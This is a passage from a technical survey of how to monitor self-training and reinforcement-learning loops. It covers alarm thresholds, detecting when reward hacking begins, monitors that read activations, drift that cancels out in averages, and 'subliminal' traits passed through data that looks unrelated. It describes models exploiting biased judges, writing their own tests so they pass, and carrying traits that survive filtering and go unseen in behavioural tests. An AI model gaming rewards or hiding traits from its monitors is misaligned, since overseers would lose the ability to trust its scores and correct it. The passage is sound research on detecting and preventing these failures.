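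Thresholds from another model are a poor substitute. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) flags a model as risky if its entropy before reinforcement learning is below 0.18. This rule flagged three of five checkpoints in the Qwen models studied, but the paper claims only that lower entropy predicts worse results in general, not that the cut-off will carry over to other models. Entropy differed widely across Verma's runs. It was about 0.4 to 0.5 in one family of runs and 2.6 to 3.8 in another, while a search agent started at 0.188. A floor of 0.10 would leave the search agent's entropy very little room to fall before the alarm went off, and would be practically useless for the runs that started above 2.6.

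### The claim of 30 to 100 steps' warning

The warning time is the number of steps between an alarm and the failure it predicts. Verma says it is 30 to 100 steps in most failed runs, counted back from the point where the reward curve visibly breaks. Besides entropy and KL divergence, the warning signs include a shrinking spread of rewards, jumps in gradient size and more badly formatted answers. A warning that early would leave enough time to save a copy of the model and investigate. However, the book has no table of runs to support the range, and its individual cases offer little evidence for it.

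In four runs of a search agent, Verma reports that the number of searches per question became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell, which is half the lower end of the claimed range. The book's summary lists one run as crashed or unstable, another as out of memory, and another as having learned nothing, so it is unclear how many had a collapse in reward to predict. Verma's proposed alarm threshold, 1.5 times the usual number of searches, comes from the same runs.

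In a programming run, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps. Verma counts this as 30 steps' warning, measured from when entropy began to fall, though nobody could have known then that the fall would continue. If entropy fell steadily, it would have crossed the suggested floor of 0.10 at about step 25, and the ten-step rule would have triggered the alarm at about step 35, after entropy had reached 0.03. Another run in the same series collapsed between steps 18 and 22, too early for 30 steps' warning.

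Verma also reports that the training curves trail the model's real ability by 50 to 100 steps. This lag is different from the time between an alarm and a failure, and Verma says it is not a universal constant.

Sometimes the reward never breaks. In one version of the search agent, the reward held steady at 0.50 while accuracy fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent, so there was no break from which to measure the warning time. This case is the most relevant to loops in which a model grades the answers, because they typically fail when the judge's approval stays high while quality falls. Verma's runs used programs to check the answers, so they can't show how much warning the same signals would give when a judge is fooled. In Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote run, the signals jumped only as accuracy collapsed, which is a reason to expect less warning.

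Verma is more careful about false alarms. Because entropy can also be low in healthy runs, the book recommends only a warning and a saved checkpoint when low entropy is the only problem. Apart from outright technical failures, it recommends stopping a run when entropy is low, the rewards have lost their spread and accuracy on separate test questions has stopped improving. This rule is sensible, but measuring accuracy requires labels, so a team without them could use only the part that leads to a warning.

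### Runs with a known onset

To measure warning time properly, researchers need to know when the trouble began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL that makes this possible by planting a known bias in the judge. The training reward was

reward = clean score + 0.5·b,

where an ordinary judge gives the clean score from a list of criteria, and b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a rigid format, polite or reassuring phrases, and praise of the answer itself. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and health questions, with one feature in each run.

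The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the self-praise run on health questions, the model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 afterward, whereas the same training without the planted bias raised it to 47.4.

Wang and colleagues dated the onset to the first step when both the average bonus and the feature's share of answers with near-maximum rewards reached set minimums. Any single pair of minimums would be arbitrary, so they tried 12 pairs, with minimums of 0.08 to 0.12 for the average bonus and 15 to 30 per cent for the share, and chose the step that came up most often. Each bonus is worth 0.5, so an average of 0.08 to 0.12 means 16 to 24 per cent of all answers were earning it, and the habit was already well established by the onset date.

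They then tested several detectors, none of which had access to the clean scores or the bonuses. The main detector was an agent, a language model that could read the prompts, answers and rewards from any step and run its own analyses. It compared early outputs with late ones, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and then searched for the step where the change began. For comparison, they gave the same files to Claude Code, a general programming agent. They also tested two simpler monitors that read three answers, with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. One of these monitors was also given the rewards. The table gives the onset step each detector identified.

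| Run | Onset (range) | Agent | Claude Code with Opus | Per-output monitor | Monitor with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, polite phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | missed | missed |
| Health, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | missed | missed |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 | 190 |
| Instructions, rigid format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 | 263 |
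| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | missed | missed |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 | 290 |

The agent found all six onsets, four of them to within seven steps. The simple monitors missed every health run. An invitation to "feel free" to ask more looks harmless at the end of one medical answer, and the problem is visible only when the phrase starts to appear in many answers. Seeing the rewards did not help the monitor. However, the agent had a much larger budget and read about 17 times as many tokens per run, though this still cost only about five cents.

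Wang and colleagues describe the test as offline retrospective detection, in which the agent could consult the whole log, including the steps after the onset, so these results do not show that it could have given a warning. The agent placed the start of the health run's self-praise at step 454, six steps before the reference onset, by looking back from a later point, when the habit was obvious. In an early trial with another model, the agent compared only the beginning and end of a run and placed the onset at step 631 instead of 116. When the researchers limited the number of analyses in the main tests, the agent also tended to place the onset too late in several runs.

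The experiment therefore measures how well the agent diagnoses a run after the fact. That is useful for choosing which checkpoint to return to, but a test of warning time would have to show the agent only the log up to each step and record when the agent first raises the alarm.

The experiment also doesn't measure false alarms. The detector test left out the two runs in which the policy never exploited the bonus, so every run the agent examined contained a real problem. The agent could finish without raising an alarm, but the results cannot show how often it would do so on a run without a problem. In the health run that rewarded particular words, it placed the onset within five steps but described the problem as longer answers. A detector that relies on length could also flag runs without a problem. Claude Code's estimate for the rigid-format run was 180 steps before the onset, and in a live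 run the team could not have known whether this was an early warning or a mistake.

CHERRL is more informative about how much time a team would have. In the health run where the shortcut was using particular words, the share of answers using it rose from 20 per cent at step 93 to 60 per cent at step 111. A check every 50 steps could have missed the whole rise. In the rigid-format run, the rise from 20 to 30 per cent took 140 steps, probably because the small model found the format difficult to produce. Increasing the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset in the health run from step 133 to step 70.

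The policy also tended to discover a feature sooner if that feature appeared more often in good answers early in training. This makes early detection harder, because the skew then starts growing at the same time as real improvement.

### How onset varies between identical runs

Each onset in the CHERRL table comes from a single run, and another run with the same settings could have given a quite different number. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured this variation in 325 training runs with 33 combinations of settings. Small Qwen3 models learned to solve programming problems in two environments, each with a known loophole. In one, a model could write its own tests and pass those instead of the real ones. In the other, it could earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the problem.

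Deng and colleagues ran eight of the combinations ten times each, changing only the random seed. They repeatedly split each set of ten runs into two groups of five and used one group's median onset to predict the other's. The average error was 23.5 per cent, and the error for the least predictable combination was 44.5 per cent. The combination with the lowest learning rate had zero error, probably because most of its runs never reached the onset and the researchers recorded the last step instead. Without that combination, the average error is 27 per cent.

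If onset is typically at step 200, an error of 23.5 per cent is 47 steps, which is longer than the lower end of Verma's claimed warning time. A team that scheduled its first inspection for step 180 because an earlier run had failed at step 200 could easily be too late. For the same reason, a warning time from one or two runs is weak evidence about the next run, even with identical settings.

The measured warning time also depends on how onset is defined. Deng and colleagues put onset at the first step where at least half of the outputs exploit the loophole, which is much later than in CHERRL. In the CHERRL health run with particular words, an alarm at step 100 would have been nine steps late by CHERRL's definition. The shortcut's share passed one half between steps 103 and 111, so the same alarm would have been a few steps early if onset were set at half of the outputs. Warning times from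 different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers define onset the same way.

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that predicts the onset before a run begins. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and any other result, and it learns from reference runs how rewarding one answer changes the rest. After training on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3 per cent. Estimating that median from five real runs of the larger model gave more than twice the error, because the median of five runs is noisy.

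The simulator needs labels from reference runs in which a test suite has identified the exploits. But a team can collect these labels once, on a small model, and use the forecast to decide when to check more often. In the experiments, starting with easy problems brought the onset forward compared with many other orders, and so did drawing more answers per problem, so both settings call for earlier checks. The share of exploits before training was a poor guide to the onset, since some models that started with more exploits took longer to reach it.

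### Keeping the alarm out of the reward

Rewarding a model for not triggering a monitor tends to weaken the monitor. A team should therefore keep the metrics its alarms use out of the training reward where possible, though it can't do this for self-agreement in a majority-vote loop.

A monitor that plays no part in the reward can remain accurate while the model changes. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained one for a 20-billion-parameter programming model before the model had learned to cheat. The monitor learned to use the programming model's internal activations to distinguish honest from dishonest solutions written by another language model. The researchers then froze the monitor and applied it to a version of the programming model that had learned to exploit its tests during 360 steps of reinforcement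 learning. Among 553 responses, the monitor flagged every one labelled as cheating and raised 14 false alarms. Ten of the 14 wrongly flagged responses contained passages that another model had marked as related to cheating.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the monitor to guide training, and cheating stayed near zero even when they trained for twice as long. This is an encouraging exception to the general rule, but it comes from one environment and a kind of cheating the researchers had anticipated. The monitor reads the model's activations for each response, so we can infer little from its success about whether an average such as the verdict rate would stay reliable if it were part of the reward.

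## Drift that leaves the averages unchanged

A threshold helps only if the monitored figure changes, but a loop can go wrong while every average stays near its baseline. In the simplest case, two changes cancel each other out.

### Opposite changes that cancel

Suppose a team measures refusals on 500 medical questions and 500 requests for help with weapons. At the start, the policy refuses 10 per cent of the medical questions and 90 per cent of the weapons requests. After some training, it refuses 20 per cent and 80 per cent respectively. The average refusal rate is 50 per cent both times, although the policy now refuses twice as many medical questions and helps with twice as many weapons requests.

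Calculating the rate separately for each topic shows both changes. With 500 prompts per topic, the standard error of each rate is about 1.3 points at the start, so a ten-point change is more than seven standard errors.

Tracking more topics makes drift within each one harder to detect unless the team adds prompts. If the team divides the same 1,000 prompts among 20 topics, each rate is based on 50 answers and has a standard error of 4.2 points. An alarm set at three standard errors then requires a change of almost 13 points, so it would catch a rise from 10 to 20 per cent in fewer than a third of checks. Restoring the earlier precision would take 500 prompts per topic, or 10,000 in all. False alarms also increase, to an average of about 27 over 500 checks of 20 figures, compared with 1.35 for a single figure. Widening the limits to 3.8 standard errors brings the average back to 1.35, but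 then a topic's rate has to change by 16 points to trigger an alarm.

The team can detect changes in small groups more easily by combining the groups in a way that ignores direction. It measures each topic's distance from the baseline in standard errors, squares the distances and adds them up. With 20 topics, the sum averages 20 if nothing has changed, and exceeds 42 by chance in about 0.27 per cent of checks. If ten topics go from 10 to 20 per cent and ten go from 90 to 80, the sum averages about 147, even though most of the separate alarms would not go off. The method is weak when only one topic changes, because a ten-point shift in one topic adds only about 6 to the sum. It also misses changes that cancel within a topic, such as more refusals of questions about doses and fewer of questions about poisons, so someone still has to decide beforehand which differences matter.

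### Problems chosen to keep the model unsure

Some figures barely move because the training method selects data that holds them in place. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics problems, and the Solver answers each of them ten times. If a share p of the answers match the most common one, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive problems, is

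1 − 2·|p − 1/2|,

which is highest when p is one half. The loop keeps only the problems on which three to seven of the ten answers match, and it trains the Solver with the majority answer as the pseudo-label. When the loop selects its training problems, average self-agreement on them is therefore between 30 and 70 per cent in every round, however often the majority is wrong.

*AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write problems, solve them and correct the solutions. In each round, the model writes 1,000 problems and answers each one 16 times. The loop trains the solver only on problems whose answer entropy is between 0.3 and 0.7 of the maximum possible for 16 answers. If eight answers to 47 + 38 were 75 and eight were 85, the entropy on this scale would be 0.25, and the loop would exclude the problem as already mastered.

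Both teams checked their pseudo-labels against a stronger model's answers. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o on 200 problems per round, and Gao and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the share of pseudo-labels that matched.

| Round | R-Zero, majority vote | AERO, majority vote | AERO, labels used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 70.0% | 72.3% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 62.3% | 75.0% |
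| 3 | 63.0% | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| 4 | – | 43.3% | 61.0% |
| 5 | – | 35.1% | 50.9% |

AERO tells the model that its most common answer is wrong and prompts it for a new solution, then does the same with the second most common answer. If the two new solutions agree, AERO trains on their answer instead of the majority answer. This was clearly better than voting, but about half of the labels were still wrong by the fifth round.

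Both teams attribute the decline to harder problems. Huang and colleagues offer some direct evidence for this. The Solver saved after the first round got 59 per cent of the first round's problems right but only 47 per cent of the third round's. But it had just trained on problems from the first round's Challenger, which may have raised its first score. The untrained model's score went from 48 to 52.5 and then 44 per cent, and with 200 problems the net fall could be chance. GPT-4o probably also makes more mistakes on harder problems, which would exaggerate the fall in label accuracy. Difficulty plausibly explains part of the decline, but the evidence doesn't show that it explains all of it.

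AERO's filter still allows the share of newly written problems that fall within the entropy range to change. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the table, that share rose from 47.5 to 70.9 per cent. The model may have been getting better at writing problems of the right difficulty, as Gao and colleagues infer from the rise, but the labels were getting worse at the same time.

Falling label accuracy did not immediately make the models worse. In R-Zero, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 per cent over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. The selection rule was the same before and after the peak, so self-agreement on the selected problems could not have shown when to stop training.

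*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to tasks without a single right answer by replacing the vote with a judge that trains alongside the other two models. The loop picks the tasks on which the judge's scores for the Solver's answers vary most, and this selection also keeps the spread of scores high.

The judge learns from pairs of answers that the loop ranks by how it produced them. In some pairs, the loop ranks the Solver's answer above the Challenger's answer to the same task, and in others it ranks an answer assembled from solved subtasks above one written in a single attempt. Chu and colleagues tested these rankings with Claude Opus 4.8, which had no part in the training. Its agreement with the Solver-over-Challenger rankings fell from 87.9 to about 66 per cent, while its agreement with the subtask rankings rose from 21.1 per cent to roughly 70–80 per cent.

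This is an example of cancellation in a real loop, because if the two classes were equally common, overall agreement would have risen from about 55 to 70 per cent and hidden the decline in one of them. Chu and colleagues also attribute the decline to harder tasks, on which both models write weak answers and the gap in quality narrows. Benchmark scores rose through all ten rounds despite the decline, perhaps because the subtask pairs became reliable as the others became less reliable.

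Majority votes can be wrong on easy questions as well as hard ones. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains models on questions about videos, computes the right answers by running programs, so its check does not depend on another model. Majority votes over eight answers would have been wrong for 56.8 per cent of questions with a 4-billion-parameter model and 48.2 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter one. The error rate was between 50.8 and 53.5 per cent at every difficulty level. For 21.3 per cent of the smaller model's questions, all eight answers agreed on the same wrong option, so a filter requiring unanimity would have kept them.

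Harder problems don't always lead to worse labels. When Yu and colleagues ran their loop with 2,000 correctly answered problems in the training data, the pseudo-labels became more accurate even as the loop moved on to harder problems.

A team can recover some of the lost information by measuring self-agreement on a fixed set of problems that the loop does not select. This measurement can then change, but a rise is as ambiguous as it is in any majority-vote loop.

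### Worse images that still look typical

In Chen and Pan's experiment with image generators, two natural warning signs, diversity and likelihood, looked normal while quality fell, even though nothing held them fixed. The images kept most of their original diversity. To check likelihood, Chen and Pan measured how improbable the images were under the starting model and set a boundary at 0.414, which only 5 per cent of the starting model's own images exceeded. After training, the figure was 0.345 with the frozen judge and 0.378 with the shared one, both within the normal range.

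This is partly because the starting model often failed to follow prompts, so images that ignored part of the prompt were already ordinary before training. Training could make such mistakes more common without producing any image that would have looked unusual before. In one example, a cat that should have been looking out of a window turned towards the viewer. The picture was coherent, so the error was apparent only from the prompt.

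The 0.414 boundary is designed for single images. An average over thousands of images fluctuates much less, so a team could have set a far tighter limit on the average and might have detected a shift. But a tight limit on diversity would also have stopped the runs that rewarded confidence in removing noise, which were nearly harmless even though diversity fell much further in them.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

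A model can also acquire a trait from data that appears to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt tells the teacher model that it loves, for example, cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
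3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student, which is a fresh copy of the same model without the prompt about cats, trains on the remaining sequences.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

In one of Nief and colleagues' tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to 50.4 per cent after the model was trained on number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. A word count on the training data would have shown no mention of wolves, and a judge that checked the sequences would have had no reason to reject them. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted traits through code and written reasoning.

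Filtering training data is a common remedy, and OpenAI used it to stop the spread of goblins by removing creature words. But these experiments show that a trait can persist even after every mention of it is removed.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and the student had to share a starting model or behave very similarly. Their theorem suggests why. The following is a simplified version. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ to them. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes a small step towards the teacher's output, its weights move by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is proportional to

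Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The overlap cannot be negative, whatever the input. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore either moves the student towards the teacher's change in weights or leaves the overlap at zero. This result does not establish the size of the effect. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the inequality no longer follows.

Self-training loops usually satisfy the condition, because each round starts from either the weights that produced the data or the same original model. But a shared starting model is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia and OLMo language models. They also trained control students on numbers from models without the trait. The table shows how many students ended up more likely than any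 control to name the teacher's animal, and the median increase in probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
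| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect still occurred without a shared starting model, but it was usually small. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models required training the student for so long that it became worse at ordinary text.

Sharing a starting model mattered less in the kind of distillation that DeepSeek uses, where the teacher grades each token of the student's own text. When Tang and colleagues tested it, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a starting model gave no consistent advantage. This is easier to explain than the experiments with numbers, because the teacher can assign a higher probability to "bear" even where the text contains no animals. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing animal names from the comparison greatly reduced the transfer,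 though some remained when teacher and student came from the same model.

Other experiments suggest that subliminal learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it after training all the weights of a much smaller model, so the title of Nief and colleagues' paper overstates the case. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen and, more weakly, in Gemma, but found essentially none in Ministral.

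The trait must also be one that can be induced by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that traits that could not be induced this way, such as a love of raccoons or giraffes, did not pass through the training data.

Aggregate figures sometimes contain part of the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that preserved only how often each number appeared. These produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in the Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in the OLMo models. A team that compared number frequencies with those of the starting model could therefore have detected a change in some runs, but the frequencies would not have shown that it was related to animals.

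Testing the student's behaviour is more direct, but the team has to look for the right trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait can also strengthen related traits in the student. Nief and colleagues saw a similar problem in their counts, as students of wolf-loving teachers often chose the wolverine.

### A trait over ten generations

A loop repeats the transfer, so the trait could fade or grow. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model to express a love of owls and passed the trait down three chains of ten generations. Each student was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers produced by the previous generation. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the first generation of students and 21.1 per cent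 in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

The trait persisted without growing, so this was not runaway drift. Starting each generation from the original model may have prevented growth, since changes to the weights could not build up. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because an unusually large share of the teacher's output passed the filter, so other chains might lose the trait sooner.

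Whether a test could detect the trait depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The students had trained with Qwen's default prompt. When Vo and colleagues left it empty, the tenth generation mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, so a count of owls would have looked normal. Yet on all 20 test questions, the students' internal activations still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers' did. Nief and colleagues' wolf-loving student mentioned wolves in only 12.9 per cent of answers without its usual prompt. Behavioural tests should therefore include both the system prompt used in training and the one users will see.

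Comparing activations required the original teachers, which a team looking for an unknown trait would not have. Vo and colleagues also tried a method that needs only the student and the original model. They computed the average difference between the two models' activations and added a large multiple of it to the original model's activations as it wrote. With the empty prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 18.9 per cent of its answers, although the student mentioned none. Differences from two control chains, one with no trait and one in which the trait had died out, produced no mentions of owls. The method could in principle bring out a hidden trait without labels, but in this experiment the questions were about animals and the researchers knew to count owls.

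## What an alarm should trigger, and what a few labels add

When a statistic crosses its threshold, the team knows that something has changed but usually not whether the change is harmful. To find out, it needs an *anchor*, a source of evidence outside the loop, such as an answer key, an independent scorer or a person who reads the answers. Consulting an anchor costs far more than computing an average, so an alarm is most useful for choosing which outputs to check.

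### A controller that decides when to check

Chen and Pan automated this decision for their image generators, in which the judge shares weights with the policy. Their controller works as follows:

1. For the first 250 of 2,000 training steps, the judge changes along with the policy. The controller then saves a copy of the judge, and from then on this locked copy supplies the rewards.
2. At every later step, the policy makes 12 images for one prompt. The locked copy and the live judge, whose weights are still changing, both score each image. The gap h is the live score minus the locked score.
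3. The controller averages h² over the 12 images to get d, then smooths it: new m = 0.98 · old m + 0.02 · d.
4. It compares m with its values over the last 200 steps. If m is unusually high, the three images with the largest h go to the panel of outside scorers.
5. The panel's scores, converted to the judge's scale, replace the judge's scores for those three images. A straight line fitted to the differences between panel and judge supplies a correction for the other nine.

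The budget determines what counts as unusually high. To send out one image in 16, the controller triggers when m is in the top quarter of its recent values and sends out three images in 12 at those steps (1/4 × 3/12 = 1/16). It would send out about as many images in a healthy run whose gap merely fluctuated, so a trigger doesn't mean anything is wrong.

Without outside scores, training with a locked judge lowered the main model's GenEval score from 49.5 to 44.9 and its DPG-Bench score from 76.9 to 74.5. The table compares the controller with a fixed schedule that sends out the same share of images.

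| Share of images scored outside | Fixed schedule (GenEval / DPG-Bench) | Controller (GenEval / DPG-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 58.2 / 80.0 | 58.4 / 80.1 |
| 1/16 | 58.5 / 80.5 | 60.2 / 81.3 |
| 1/32 | 55.6 / 79.3 | 57.5 / 80.1 |
| 1/64 | 50.1 / 75.8 | 53.5 / 78.0 |

The controller's advantage grew as outside scores became scarcer. The same happened with Show-o2, where the controller led by 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0 points on GenEval at the three smallest budgets.

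At 1/16, the controller also beat a run in which a separate 7-billion-parameter judge scored every image, which reached 56.0 and 79.0. Much of that lead comes from having the locked judge also score noisier versions of each image, as it did in all the runs in the table. Those extra scores added 4.1 GenEval points to the fixed schedule at 1/16. Without them, the fixed schedule reached 54.4, less than the run with the separate judge. The comparison with the fixed schedule is therefore the fairer measure of what the controller contributes.

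The gap cannot reveal any bias that both copies share. It is zero at the moment of locking, however bad the judge already is. If the judge accepts vans as trucks at step 250, both copies will keep accepting them, and a policy that learns to draw vans may not widen the gap. With a separate judge that never changes, the gap would always be zero. In a run without outside scores, the gap rose as benchmark results fell, with a correlation of −0.89, but any two quantities that move steadily during training will correlate strongly.

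### An answer key that training never uses

Chen and Pan's panel supplies part of the reward, so the policy can learn to exploit the panel too. When the panel scored every finished image, the average score it gave rose sharply, but the GenEval score reached only 51.5, compared with 54.4 when the panel scored one image in 16.

Zhou avoided this problem by keeping the outside evidence out of training. In the audit of the self-grading Qwen model, a program extracted the policy's final answer, put it in a standard form and compared it with an answer key that never appeared in a prompt or affected a reward. A team that repeatedly chose checkpoints by their results on the same few questions would gradually lose this protection, because it would be selecting checkpoints that do well on those particular questions.

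A team can also make the judge more reliable by requiring it to write down its own answer before any comparison. In Zhou's commit-first test, this lowered the false-positive rate to 0.012, from 0.719 under a prompt that only told the judge to solve the problem. The test had only about 90 wrong answers, so the lower rate amounts to roughly one mistake.

An independent judge's false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on the same problems, which was about 7 per cent here. The false-positive rate was much higher under the weaker prompt, so the policy's answer was influencing the judge's supposedly independent solution.

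An independent judge also makes the verdict rate informative. In one Gemma run, Zhou took the reward from a Qwen judge that solved the problems blind. After training, the judge accepted 17.5 per cent of the policy's answers, and 17.7 per cent were correct. In the matching run with ordinary self-grading, the judge accepted 80.4 per cent, but only 18.9 per cent were correct. The new reward did not raise the policy's accuracy, but it stopped the verdict rate from rising when accuracy did not.

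The method suits only tasks that have checkable answers and that the judge can solve. Zhou's judge had room to reason and the policy did not, and few loops have a judge so much more capable than the policy. If both drop the carry in 47 + 38, the judge will write 75 and then accept the policy's 75. On the programming task where a judge chose the best of 16 answers, having the judge commit to its own answer first reduced the gap between approval and true success from 37.8 to 22.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 58.8 to 63.7 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

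### How many labels a check needs

A team needs very few labels to expose a gross failure. Suppose the judge accepts 94 per cent of answers, and the team labels 30 answers chosen at random. About 28 would be correct if the true accuracy were also 94 per cent, but only about six if it were 20 per cent. In the second case, the standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 30), or 7.3 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 6 and 34 per cent, far below the judge's acceptance rate.

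Small changes in accuracy are much more expensive to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a team needs about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

labelled answers from each checkpoint. A rise from 20 to 25 per cent requires about 1,090 and a fall to 15 per cent about 900. Once the team has labelled the baseline, each further comparison therefore takes about 1,000 new labels.

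Using the same questions at both checkpoints can reduce the number of questions needed. If only a tenth of them switch between right and wrong, about 300 are enough to detect a five-point change in accuracy. If the questions are sums, one answer key can grade every later checkpoint, but if they ask for essays, somebody has to read 300 new answers each time.

A team may care more about whether the judge has become lenient. Detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 65 to 91 per cent, as in Zhou's main experiment, takes about 36 wrong answers per checkpoint. Finding that many means labelling 45 answers if 80 per cent of them are wrong, but 360 if only 10 per cent are.

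### Correcting a large sample with a small one

A team can combine its few labels with the judge's many verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the judge's average and use the labels to correct it:

estimate = average verdict on the unlabelled answers + average of (label − verdict) on the labelled answers.

Suppose the judge accepts 94 per cent of 10,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 100, it accepts 93, but people find that only 20 of the 100 are right. The correction is 20 − 93 = −73 points, so the estimated accuracy is 94 − 73 = 21 per cent. The estimate requires no assumption about how the judge reaches its verdicts. Because the labels come from the current policy's answers, the team does not have to rely on an old calibration, as it would with Rogan and Gladen's formula.

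The estimate is right on average but can still be imprecise. *PPI++* (2023) points out that inaccurate predictions can make the result less certain than using the labels alone, and solves this by giving the verdicts an adjustable weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as

λ · average verdict on the unlabelled answers + average of (label − λ · verdict) on the labelled answers.

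With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the original method. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that with the best λ and unlimited verdicts, each label is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. It also proves that if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it grades, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

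The table applies this formula to Zhou's judge.

| Judge | ρ² | What 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge before training | 0.08 | 109 labels |
| Ordinary judge after training | 0.007 | 101 labels |
| Judge that solves the problem itself, after training | 0.91 | more than 1,000 labels |

Once the policy has learned to fool the judge, the judge's verdicts add almost nothing. Under the original method, with λ = 1, using them would make 100 labels worth only about 74. The independent solver would save far more than half the labels because it is much better at the task than the policy. Dorner and colleagues likewise found savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

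These formulas need a random sample, so a team can't apply them to the images that Chen and Pan's controller deliberately selects as suspicious. Li cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that, for this kind of estimate, choosing what to label according to uncertainty is no better in the long run than a fixed budget. Even so, Li found it essential to divide the sample by topic. When quality fell mildly in one topic, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the drop, but one that pooled all topics never did, even when a stronger judge checked 30 per cent of the answers. A sensible plan is to reserve part of the label budget for a random sample and use the rest on whatever an alarm flags.

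### Pausing, rolling back and repairing

The right response to an alarm depends on what has changed. A team that blames the policy when the judge has shifted may discard a healthy model. In one of Li's tests, only the judge changed. With 200 human-labelled answers and frequent re-scoring, the monitor attributed the change to the product in none of 60 runs. With 50 labelled answers and a quarter as many re-scorings, it did so in 48 of 60.

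Pausing training is the easiest response, and it gives the team time to collect labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on the models' own majority answers. Performance improved at first and then fell rapidly, but the accuracy of the pseudo-labels was already declining before the fall. Checking a sample of pseudo-labels against correct labels during a pause could therefore reveal trouble before performance drops.

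**Rolling back** to an earlier checkpoint can recover much of the accuracy a run has lost. In the M-GRPO experiments, for example, the best checkpoint was far more accurate than the last. But the team needs labels to find the best checkpoint, and it can expect the same failure if it resumes training with the same reward.

**Replacing the judge** has had mixed results. When Zhou trained the Qwen policy against a Llama judge, there was still a 40-point gap between approval and accuracy. Using the independent solver's verdicts as the reward worked much better, and the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. Chen and Pan's locked copy removed 89 per cent of the extra divergence caused by shared weights, but the outside panel's scores still fell because the policy could exploit the locked copy.

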